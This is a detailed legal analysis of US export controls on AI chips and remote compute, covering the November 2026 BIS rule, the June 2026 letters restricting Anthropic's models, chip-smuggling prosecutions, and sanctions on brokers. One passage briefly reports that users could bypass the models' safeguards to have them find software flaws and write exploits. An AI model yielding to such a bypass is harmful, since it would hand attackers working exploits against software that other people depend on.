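The licence requirement that BIS extended worldwide in October 2023 covers advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that BIS did not say expressly whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" the Chinese company that rented it. Chinese companies appeared to be able to rent chips that they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

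BIS gave a partial answer on 13 May 2025. It warned that a supplier could need a licence to send chips to a cloud company that would use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in the embargoed countries, and that a cloud company could need one to use chips it already had for such training. Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026) describes the trigger for the licence requirement as reason to know that the access will benefit users in those countries. But BIS was relying on narrower controls, the "catch-all" controls in Part 744 of its regulations that concern weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. A supplier needed a licence only if it had some reason to connect the model with such a use, and an order from a Chinese retailer for a shopping assistant would not normally provide such a reason.

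The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether BIS has authority over this business by letting it regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate did not. The House passed the current version 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, but it was still not law on 18 November, according to WilmerHale, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first. BIS had argued for the bill, apparently believing that it needed the extra power, but went ahead in November without it.

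### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and the rule took effect on publication three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS is still collecting comments. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. WilmerHale takes the attribution as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all.

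The main provision is a new section 744.24 of BIS's regulations. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers that contain them, when the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that provides or will provide restricted companies with more than a set amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of about two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The data centre can be in any foreign country.

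BIS will decide applications case by case. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse most direct sales of such chips to the same companies. On paper, a Chinese company is therefore more likely to get permission to rent a top-end chip in Norway than to buy one.

**The threshold** is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". TPP stands for total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. It is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in the group, so 757 H100s come to 11,984,824 and stay within the threshold, while 758 come to 12,000,656 and exceed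 it. National Law Review's figures for other Nvidia hardware give these limits:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most units within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 222 |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 4 |

This limit is low for a commercial data centre. Exceeding it with H100s takes 95 eight-chip servers, which draw about one megawatt, whereas BIS's May 2025 guidance had told suppliers to focus on data centres above ten megawatts. But serious AI work is still possible within the limit. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, a model it released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cut-down version of the H100. At that rate, 757 chips would complete the run in about five months.

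**Linked data centres** count as one data centre. BIS defines them as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system, so an operator cannot split a large cluster among several buildings and measure each separately. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds no clear answer in the rule on whether an operator must add together the computing power used by different customers. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same facility, each uses about 4.7 million TPP, but together they use 14.2 million. A cautious operator would count the combined total, because the limit applies to what a data centre provides to restricted "companies", in the plural.

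**Access through intermediaries** counts too, because the rule covers computing power that a data centre provides directly or indirectly. If a Singaporean middleman rents 2,000 chips and sublets them to a Chinese laboratory, the laboratory is still included in the calculation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, BIS's preamble extends this to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or provides models to it.

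The last of these could affect companies that don't think of themselves as renting out chips. In July, OpenAI and Google were selling model access to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and so providing models to companies with Chinese parents. If those models run in a data centre outside the United States and use more computing power than the threshold, new chips for that data centre may need a licence. Operators would first have to work out how much of a shared machine's capacity to attribute to one customer of a hosted model, which is much harder than counting rented servers.

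BIS expects to find these arrangements through **customer checks**. A chip supplier must obtain information about how the data centre screens its own customers, including whether restricted persons own or control any of them, directly or indirectly. "Knowledge" in BIS's regulations already includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier could never safely ignore obvious signs of a prohibited use. BIS now also presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

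This puts pressure on compute brokers even where BIS has no direct contact with them. A broker that keeps its customer list secret leaves the data centre unable to answer its chip supplier's questions. Katten says opaque reseller and broker arrangements can trigger the licence requirement in an allied country. It advises data centres to use contracts that ban resale to restricted countries and reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off.

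The licence requirement also continues after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later uses them to supply a restricted company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, and the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. This applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. A broker who owns no hardware and only sublets capacity may not be making a transfer. But BIS's regulations forbid anyone to cause, aid or abet a violation, which would cover a broker who hid a Chinese customer from the operator.

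Data centres that already had such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, and applying by then is not enough. BIS did not define the "significant volume" of computing power that brings an existing arrangement under this provision, although it presumably means the same threshold. Data centres that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

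The one exception is for "commercial recommender systems" that only rank, filter or suggest products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. A system that generates text or images doesn't qualify. The exception is uncertain, because Katten found a passage in the preamble stating that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after the 90 days.

### A licence for five more countries

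More importantly for hardware brokers, the rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries, whatever the chips are for. BIS chose the five because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. About 40 countries were already subject to a similar requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the Commerce Secretary can add others.

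Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports naming the parties and listing the quantities. A dealer in Singapore therefore needs a licence to sell 64 H100s to a Malaysian hospital group, but must ensure that BIS receives a report if the buyer is the Malaysian branch of an American cloud company. Before 19 November the dealer could have made either sale without a licence, so long as no restricted company was behind the buyer. The cloud company's branch would still need a licence if it rented out enough of its capacity to Chinese companies, because section 744.24 has no exception for American operators.

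### What a compute broker may still do

The new data-centre control does not cover rental below the threshold or rental of chips too slow to fall under the advanced-chip controls. It also does not cover rental of chips located in the United States, because those chips have never been exported. National Law Review observes that BIS wrote the whole rule about foreign data centres, so section 744.24 does not stop a Chinese company from renting a large cluster in Virginia.

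Staying below the threshold is not always enough, because BIS now claims that some rentals were already illegal. It reads its October 2023 rule as requiring a licence when a restricted company buys a data centre's capacity or is its "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning that it uses more than half of the total computing power. The test has no minimum size. If a small data centre in Johor rents out all of its 500 H100s to one Chinese company, the total is only 7.9 million TPP, but on BIS's reading the chips were "for" that company and needed a licence. The same company could rent 500 of the 5,000 chips in a larger data centre without breaking either rule, provided that other restricted customers didn't take the total over the threshold.

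BIS encourages companies that made such arrangements in the past to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of the earlier law contestable, with good reason. When BIS issued the October 2023 rule, it asked the public how it should deal with Chinese companies renting chips through the cloud, which suggests the rule had not already banned the largest cases. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports a BIS statement that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations did not have to stop using their chips. That reassurance had limits, because BIS restated the licence requirement for restricted companies in the same clarification. Still, an operator facing a penalty for a rental in 2024 could argue that BIS had given no fair warning, as ExxonMobil successfully argued against OFAC.

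### Does the rule go beyond the statute?

One argument against the rule is that it exceeds the power Congress gave BIS. ECRA covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items. It also covers some activities of American persons, but only in connection with particular weapons, certain nuclear projects and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Congress evidently knew how to regulate services, and it did so only for Americans and for these purposes. A Malaysian company that rents computing power to a Chinese retailer is not American, and its service is for none of these purposes.

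BIS's record helps the challenger, because for years BIS advised that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its rules, and it then asked Congress for a new law. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the resulting licence requirements as "based on services provided through the use of items". The objection is that ECRA mentions only the items.

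BIS's defenders can reply that section 744.24 requires a licence for the chip, not the service, because of what someone will do with the chip. BIS has imposed controls of that kind for decades, for instance on ordinary goods bound for a missile programme. ECRA also defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, which can happen without moving the item. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

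That reply is strong when applied to the sale itself. A supplier who ships 2,000 chips to Malaysia knowing that a Chinese laboratory will use them is exporting items for a known end use, which ECRA allows BIS to regulate. The reply is weaker when an operator changes customers after the sale. The operator, the building and the type of calculation may all stay the same, so BIS has to argue that serving a different customer is a different use, or that the remote customer is the real user.

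The 90-day provision is the hardest part to defend. A data centre that had Chinese customers before November and keeps them has changed neither the use nor the user. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition a licence would lift in that case. BIS may not need a prohibition, because it can make it hard for an uncooperative operator to get its next generation of chips, which most operators will want.

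BIS's request for the Remote Access Security Act is weak evidence that it lacks authority over remote access under current law. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they have, and courts draw few conclusions from bills that never pass. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would interpret ECRA without deferring to BIS. But judicial review may be difficult to get, because ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge federal regulations. A challenger would have to show that BIS had acted outside its powers altogether or had violated the Constitution.

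### The June 2026 letters on model access

The November rule affects model access only through the chips that the models run on, but the Commerce Department had already tried to control access directly. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic. The department can use such a letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules don't cover. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic had to obtain a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter treated use of a model through an API, the connection by which customers' programs send requests to the model, as a "release" of controlled technology.

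Press reports traced the letter to an American company that had warned officials of a way around the models' safeguards. Users who bypassed the safeguards could have the models find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that it could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, and it switched the models off for everyone.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved use of the model by a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention an exemption for Fable 5, but the department then lifted the restriction on that model too, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, as the Atlantic Council reported.

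No court had ruled on the letters as of 30 June, according to Mayer Brown. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the first letter, arguing in part that the department lacked the power to issue it. The restriction is no longer in force, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

The department cited two sources of authority. One is a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS regulation that lets the bureau require licences for items at risk of reaching military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The models' reported capabilities made that risk plausible. But the regulation covers only particular countries, while the letter required a licence for every foreigner, including Canadians.

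A more basic problem is that someone who queries a model receives an answer, not the weights or source code, and under BIS's three opinions, remote use without such a transfer is not an export. Mayer Brown also points out that ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the letter did not identify any item for which Anthropic's models were necessary. An answer could meet the definition, for example if it contained the design of a controlled component, but that would be a reason to control that answer, not all access to the model.

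The department's theory, if right, could greatly change the legal position of access brokers. An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it, so a reseller in Singapore would not need a licence of its own. But a reseller who disguised a foreign customer would be causing the developer to make an unlicensed export, which BIS's regulations prohibit, much as OFAC's do. A sale that now breaches Anthropic's terms of service would also violate export controls, and the reseller could face criminal charges if it knew about the restriction. The department could impose these restrictions by sending a letter to each developer, without publishing a rule. A letter confined to users in China and Russia would fit the military-intelligence regulation better than the June letter did, although it would still depend on treating access as a release.

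BIS's published rules have moved in the opposite direction. In November the agency formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That unenforced January 2025 rule covered closed models' weights and included a worldwide licensing system for chips. Unpublished weights are probably still software or technology under BIS's general rules, so sending them to a company on the Entity List would need a licence. This affects someone selling stolen weights but not an access broker, who never has the weights.

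Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control on powerful models in its temporary category for items it has not yet classified. Developers would then know which models BIS meant to cover, but not whether using one remotely is an export. The Remote Access Security Act would settle that question if Congress passed it, though BIS would still have to list the models.

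## What do prosecutors charge when no sanction was broken?

American prosecutors usually charge brokers of AI chips with export-control offences and smuggling, neither of which depends on whether OFAC has blocked the buyer. Broadly, prosecutors must show that the chips needed a licence, that nobody had one, and that the broker knew the deal was illegal. These charges are of little use against someone who sells logins to a model, because they require an item that the export rules control. The most likely charge against that seller is wire fraud, but no court appears to have applied it to model access.

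### Charges that fit a hardware broker

The penalty section of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), 50 U.S.C. 4819, closely follows the one in IEEPA, with the same four offences and the same maximum of 20 years in prison. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement in one of the Texas cases below, notes that ECRA applies to foreigners as well as Americans.

To convict a broker of **conspiracy**, prosecutors must prove that the broker willfully joined an agreement to export, re-export or transfer a controlled item without the required licence. The broker can be convicted even if the item never moves and the broker never sees it. **Aiding and abetting** requires no agreement, but the broker must have intended the illegal sale to succeed and done something to help it, and introducing the buyer could be enough.

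BIS's regulations also prohibit **acting with knowledge of a violation**, which means buying, selling, storing, financing, forwarding or otherwise servicing a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. A Malaysian dealer who resells servers that he knows were smuggled out of California breaks this rule, even if he had no part in the original export. **Evasion** covers any transaction or other action intended to evade the export rules, such as setting up a company to pose as the buyer. A broker can commit either offence without handling the goods.

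BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving willfulness, and it calculates the maximum the same way OFAC does. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials over chip-making equipment shipped to China through a Korean subsidiary, according to Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. The penalty was twice the equipment's value of $126 million.

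**Smuggling**, under 18 U.S.C. 554, carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly sent goods out of the United States illegally, or bought, sold or helped to move them before export, knowing that someone intended to export them illegally. A broker who only arranges the sale can be guilty. But the goods must leave the United States, or be intended to leave, so the statute doesn't cover chips that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to Shenzhen. It also doesn't cover a dealer in Kuala Lumpur who gets involved only after the servers arrive there, although the rule on acting with knowledge of a violation does cover that dealer.

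**False statements** are a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1001 if they are deliberate, material and about a federal matter. Exporters must also submit an export filing for any shipment that needs a licence, and a separate statute covers false filings. A broker who gives a freight company a false customer name can be liable for causing the company's false filing. Lying only to a chip seller is less clearly a false statement to the government, but ECRA also prohibits misleading the Commerce Department through another person to bring about an export.

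**Money laundering**, under 18 U.S.C. 1956, usually requires proof that the defendant knew the money came from crime and moved it to hide its origin or to promote further crime. But when money crosses the American border, the sender's intent to promote one of a list of crimes, including smuggling, can be enough, even if the money was earned legally. A broker in Hong Kong who wires a customer's legal earnings to Texas to buy chips for smuggling could therefore be guilty without handling the chips. A foreigner can be charged only if part of the conduct takes place in the United States and the sum exceeds $10,000.

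Prosecutors have used this charge in recent chip cases. In October 2026 they arrested the owner of a California technology company over more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that he was charged with an export conspiracy, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, and that the servers allegedly travelled through Malaysia and Singapore. The Department of Justice (2025) listed the same three charges in a Florida case.

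Sellers of stolen technology face a different charge, under trade secret law. It is a crime to buy or receive a trade secret knowing it was stolen, if the defendant intends to benefit someone other than the owner and knows the owner will be harmed. Unpublished model weights could qualify as a trade secret if the developer took reasonable steps to keep them secret.

### Operation Gatekeeper

In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston-area company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities in Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation run from Texas. According to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers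 from China helped pay for the chips.

The chips came from a supplier in North Carolina and passed through Singapore and Malaysia, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth reached China, so most of the $160 million was business Hsu attempted but didn't complete. He had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence, so he would have found it hard to claim at trial that he didn't know the law. He faces up to ten years in prison. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but the prosecutors' announcement was last updated three weeks earlier and doesn't include a sentence.

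The same investigation led to charges against two other men. Prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, with conspiring to smuggle. They allege that he had workers relabel Nvidia products under an invented brand before export. They charged Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, with conspiring to violate ECRA. Both pleaded not guilty and, as of March 2026, were awaiting a jury trial in Houston, according to The Wire China.

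Yuan's case shows that a conspiracy charge requires little contact with the goods. According to Fox, BIS agents removed about $30 million worth of equipment from a New Jersey warehouse on 13 May 2025. The alleged smugglers thought an undercover agent had stolen it, and they offered him $1 million to return it. Yuan allegedly joined them on 21 May and recruited six people to inspect the equipment before the payment. By then the government had held the goods for eight days, so the plan could not have succeeded.

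It is not a defence that the government had already defeated the conspiracy's purpose. In *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003), a case about drug dealers who may have joined a conspiracy after police had seized the drugs, the Supreme Court held that this alone does not end a conspiracy. Prosecutors also allege that Yuan's company stored a separate batch of chips that did leave the country.

The harder issue for the prosecution may be what Yuan knew. An alleged conspirator asked him to make sure the inspectors didn't mention China, and he answered "Alright", which suggests that he knew there was something to hide. But when the group later discussed what to tell the authorities, Yuan wrote that they needed a response "based on the facts". His lawyers will presumably cite that message as a sign that he wanted to tell the truth, though Fox alleges that the group went on to discuss a false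 account of the customer.

### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final customer for about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan, then to that company, and then to China in unmarked boxes.

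The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought, though news reports often treat it as the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. The place of assembly matters because the smuggling statute applies only to goods leaving the United States.

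All three defendants faced charges of conspiring to violate ECRA, to smuggle, and to defraud the United States. Conspiring to obstruct a government function by deceit counts as conspiracy to defraud the United States, even if the government loses no money. The allegation that best fits this charge is that Sun and another broker prepared non-working replicas of the servers to get through a Commerce Department inspection.

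In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including a conspiracy to obstruct justice that was not among the original charges, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He pleaded under an agreement with prosecutors, but it is not public whether he will testify against Liaw. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that his sentencing is due on 8 September 2027 and names Alibaba as the recipient of the servers, which Alibaba denies.

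Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026). Liaw's lawyer had argued that the company's response to a grand jury subpoena could produce evidence for the defence. Chang remains a fugitive.

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, and an investigation led by its own board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). The board's finding deserves limited weight while the grand jury is still seeking documents. An internal inquiry in 2024 found no evidence of diversion, though prosecutors say the scheme was under way at the time.

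### The Zheng, Kelly and English case

In a third case, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial* alleges that Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, tried to buy servers from a California company for shipment to China through Thailand. In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company, and 600 of them contained chips that needed a licence for China. He signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China and later paid more than $20 million towards the order. The sale failed after the chip maker could not verify the Thai customer. A second order, for 500 servers, also failed.

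Prosecutors charged all three in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle and to violate export controls. As of May, Zheng was in jail without bail, and the government had until June to decide on formal charges, according to Gerut's report on the encrypted texts.

The defendants' messages may be the strongest evidence. When Kelly drafted an advertisement for partners that mentioned customers in China, Zheng allegedly told him to remove it because it would draw the US government's attention to an "embargo" violation. Zheng named the wrong kind of restriction, but the message still suggests that he knew the plan was illegal.

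Maximum sentences are a poor guide to what a convicted broker will serve. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

### Could fraud law reach an access broker?

Suppose a reseller in Singapore opens 500 accounts with an American developer, states that all the users are in Singapore, and sells the logins in Shenzhen. No buyer is sanctioned, and under BIS's older advice nobody has exported anything, but the reseller lied to get the accounts.

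**Wire fraud**, under 18 U.S.C. 1343, requires a scheme to obtain money or property through a material lie, an intent to defraud, and the use of interstate or international communications. It carries up to 20 years and doesn't require a controlled item. None of the charges announced in the three cases above is wire fraud, perhaps because prosecutors already had export charges with the same maximum sentence. (Singapore's prosecutors did charge fraud in their own case over server sales.)

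A fraud charge may fail if the supplier was paid in full, as suppliers often are. American courts have disagreed about whether a buyer who pays the full price commits fraud by lying about where the goods will go. In *United States v. Schwartz* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York upheld the convictions of men who had bought night-vision equipment after falsely promising not to export it illegally. A year later, in *United States v. Bruchhausen*, the Ninth Circuit overturned the wire-fraud convictions of a man who had bought American technology for the Soviet bloc while telling manufacturers it would stay in the United States. The court reasoned that the manufacturers had received their price, and that their wish to control where the products went was not property.

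Two Supreme Court decisions have changed the argument. *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) concerned a builder who helped rig the bidding for a development project in Buffalo. Prosecutors had argued that he deprived the victim of information it needed to make a good decision. The Court held unanimously that this "right to control" one's assets is not property under the fraud statutes. So prosecutors must show more than that a broker denied an AI developer the chance to choose its customers.

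*Kousisis v. United States* (2025) helps prosecutors more. A contractor won work on public projects in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy its paint supplies from a disadvantaged business. It did the painting at the agreed price and argued that the state had therefore lost nothing. The Court upheld the convictions, holding that a person who uses a material lie to obtain money or property commits fraud, even without intending to cause a financial loss.

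For chips, *Kousisis* undermines most of the reasoning in *Bruchhausen*. A server is property, and a seller who would have refused a Chinese customer has been deceived into handing it over. Prosecutors had some success with this kind of theory in 2019, when a Los Angeles jury convicted Yi-Chi Shih of mail and wire fraud as well as export offences. His accomplice had posed as a domestic customer of an American chip maker, according to Courthouse News' *Guilty Verdict in Scheme to Send Military Tech to China*. But a jury verdict sets no precedent, and this one came before both Supreme Court decisions.

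Fraud involving model access is harder to prosecute because access is a service, and the statute covers only "money or property". Prosecutors would argue that computing time costs the developer money and has a market price. They could cite *Kelly v. United States* (2020), in which the Supreme Court accepted that an employer's right to its workers' paid time can be property if the scheme aims to take that time. The broker would reply that the developer was paid in full for its computing time and lost only its choice of customer, which the statute does not protect under *Ciminelli*. The prosecution's argument seems somewhat better because the broker lies in order to obtain the service, but a court could reasonably go either way.

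Prosecutors would also have to prove that the lie was material, meaning capable of influencing the developer's decision. A published ban on Chinese customers and a record of closing their accounts are both good evidence of that. Materiality would be harder to prove if evidence showed that the developer knew a reseller had Chinese customers and kept taking its money.

The main objection is that this theory turns a breach of a company's terms into a federal crime. A student in Chengdu who gives a false country to open a $20 account tells the same lie as the reseller, and a developer could in effect write criminal law by changing its terms of service. The Supreme Court raised a similar concern in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), where it read the federal computer-hacking statute narrowly, partly because the government's broader reading would have made criminals of millions of people who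 break the rules for using a computer or website. Shih's jury also convicted him of conspiring to gain unauthorised access to a protected computer, according to The Next Web's *Engineer nabbed smuggling US military-grade chips to China faces 219 years* (2019). After *Van Buren*, a prosecutor would find it harder to bring that charge against a broker who had merely broken a developer's terms.

Fraud law has limits that protect many users. Breaking a promise is not fraud unless the person never meant to keep it, so a customer who opens an account in Singapore and later uses it in Shanghai has only breached a contract. Staying silent is generally not fraud either, unless there is a duty to speak or the silence makes another statement misleading. These limits don't protect the student, who lied at the start. The student's only protection is that prosecutors may decide the case isn't worth bringing,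 which is a weak safeguard against a charge that carries up to 20 years in prison.

Prosecutors have an easier case if the broker never paid the proper price. Someone who opens accounts with stolen cards, or uses invented identities to collect free trial credits, has cheated the developer out of money. Since some transfer stations sell access at a tenth of the official rate, investigators have good reason to ask how those brokers pay for it. Such a case wouldn't depend on the customer's nationality or on a disputed reading of *Kousisis*.

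### The American link in each case

Investigators reached most of these defendants through an American person, supplier or shipment. Hsu lived in Texas and bought from a supplier in North Carolina. Zheng's group needed servers from a California company, whose staff noticed that his own company was based in China. Yuan lives in Canada but ran a business in Virginia, where agents arrested him. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California, and *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) notes that payments for the servers passed through financial institutions in New York.

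People further along the chain are much harder to reach. Fox's complaint identifies five of Yuan's alleged co-conspirators only by number, and all five have links to companies in China or Hong Kong. Of the three people charged in the Super Micro case, only Chang, who worked in Taiwan, is still at large.

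## Can a government blacklist a broker without proving a crime?

Yes, OFAC can freeze a foreign broker's property, and BIS can cut a broker off from American technology, without charging anyone with a crime. Neither agency has to persuade a jury or bring the broker to the United States, and neither usually gives warning. Listing is therefore an obvious tool against people like Steven Chang, the Super Micro defendant who is still at large, and against access brokers whom the criminal law may not cover.

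### How the two lists work

An OFAC designation usually starts with an executive order that describes a type of conduct. The Treasury then decides who fits the description, normally after consulting the State and Justice departments. It needs only "reason to believe" that someone fits, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. In *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003), which involved a Texas charity accused of funding Hamas, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Treasury could rely on intelligence reports and hearsay. OFAC gives no advance notice because the target could use the time to move its money.

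An interagency panel called the End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS's regulations require the committee to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company qualifies for listing. A company can qualify even if it has done nothing yet, as long as there is a significant risk that it will become involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy. The committee adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

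An OFAC block and an Entity List entry differ more in their consequences than in their procedures. An OFAC block cuts a broker off from American suppliers, customers and banks. An Entity List entry is serious for a firm that needs servers, but it hardly affects a firm that sells Claude logins. Under BIS's published rules, an American developer could keep serving a listed access broker without a licence, as long as it sent the broker no controlled software.

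Either kind of listed party can ask the agency to reconsider. In November 2025, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) removed one Chinese company after a review of additional information found that the company did not pose a significant risk.

Going to court is harder, particularly against BIS, because it is exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, argued that BIS had exceeded its powers by listing it over alleged forced labour. The appeals court in Washington decided in 2022 that the claim was unlikely to succeed and refused to suspend the listing.

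Courts review OFAC's designations under the Administrative Procedure Act, as they do other agency actions. A judge asks whether the agency had substantial evidence and reasoned sensibly from it. But OFAC compiles the record itself, and IEEPA lets the government show classified parts of it to the judge alone. Oleg Deripaska, a Russian metals magnate, lost such a challenge in 2022.

Judges do occasionally find the evidence insufficient. In 2021 a judge suspended the Pentagon's listing of Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker. The Pentagon had relied on the company's investments in 5G and AI and on an award its founder had received from the Chinese government. The case did not involve an OFAC list, but the judge applied the kind of review that OFAC would face.

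### Sanctions for stolen trade secrets

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), in force since January 2023, is the American sanctions law that best fits a broker of stolen technology. It applies to a foreigner who has knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets since the Act took effect. The theft must also be reasonably likely to cause, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to the country's security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. The Act does not define "significant", which gives the government considerable discretion.

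It also covers anyone who gives such a theft significant financial, material or technological support, or who supplies goods or services for it. As written, this provision doesn't require the supporter to know about the theft. The government can then extend the penalties to companies that a listed person owns or controls, to people who act on that person's behalf, and to the chief executives and directors of listed companies. A broker who finds a buyer for stolen chip designs could qualify as a participant, a supporter, or someone who benefited by taking a commission.

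For a company, the government must choose at least five of twelve penalties. The twelve include a freeze on its property, a place on the Entity List, a limit on loans from American banks, and bans on foreign exchange and bank transfers. For an individual, the penalties are a property freeze and exclusion from the United States.

The government first used PAIPA on 24 February 2026, more than three years after it became law. The target was Sergey Zelenyuk's company Matrix LLC, which trades as Operation Zero. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes it as a Russian broker of exploits, which are code or techniques that use software flaws to gain unauthorised access. American authorities say its network bought at least eight stolen exploits from a former employee of an American defence contractor, who later pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft. It allegedly resold them to at least one unauthorised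 user.

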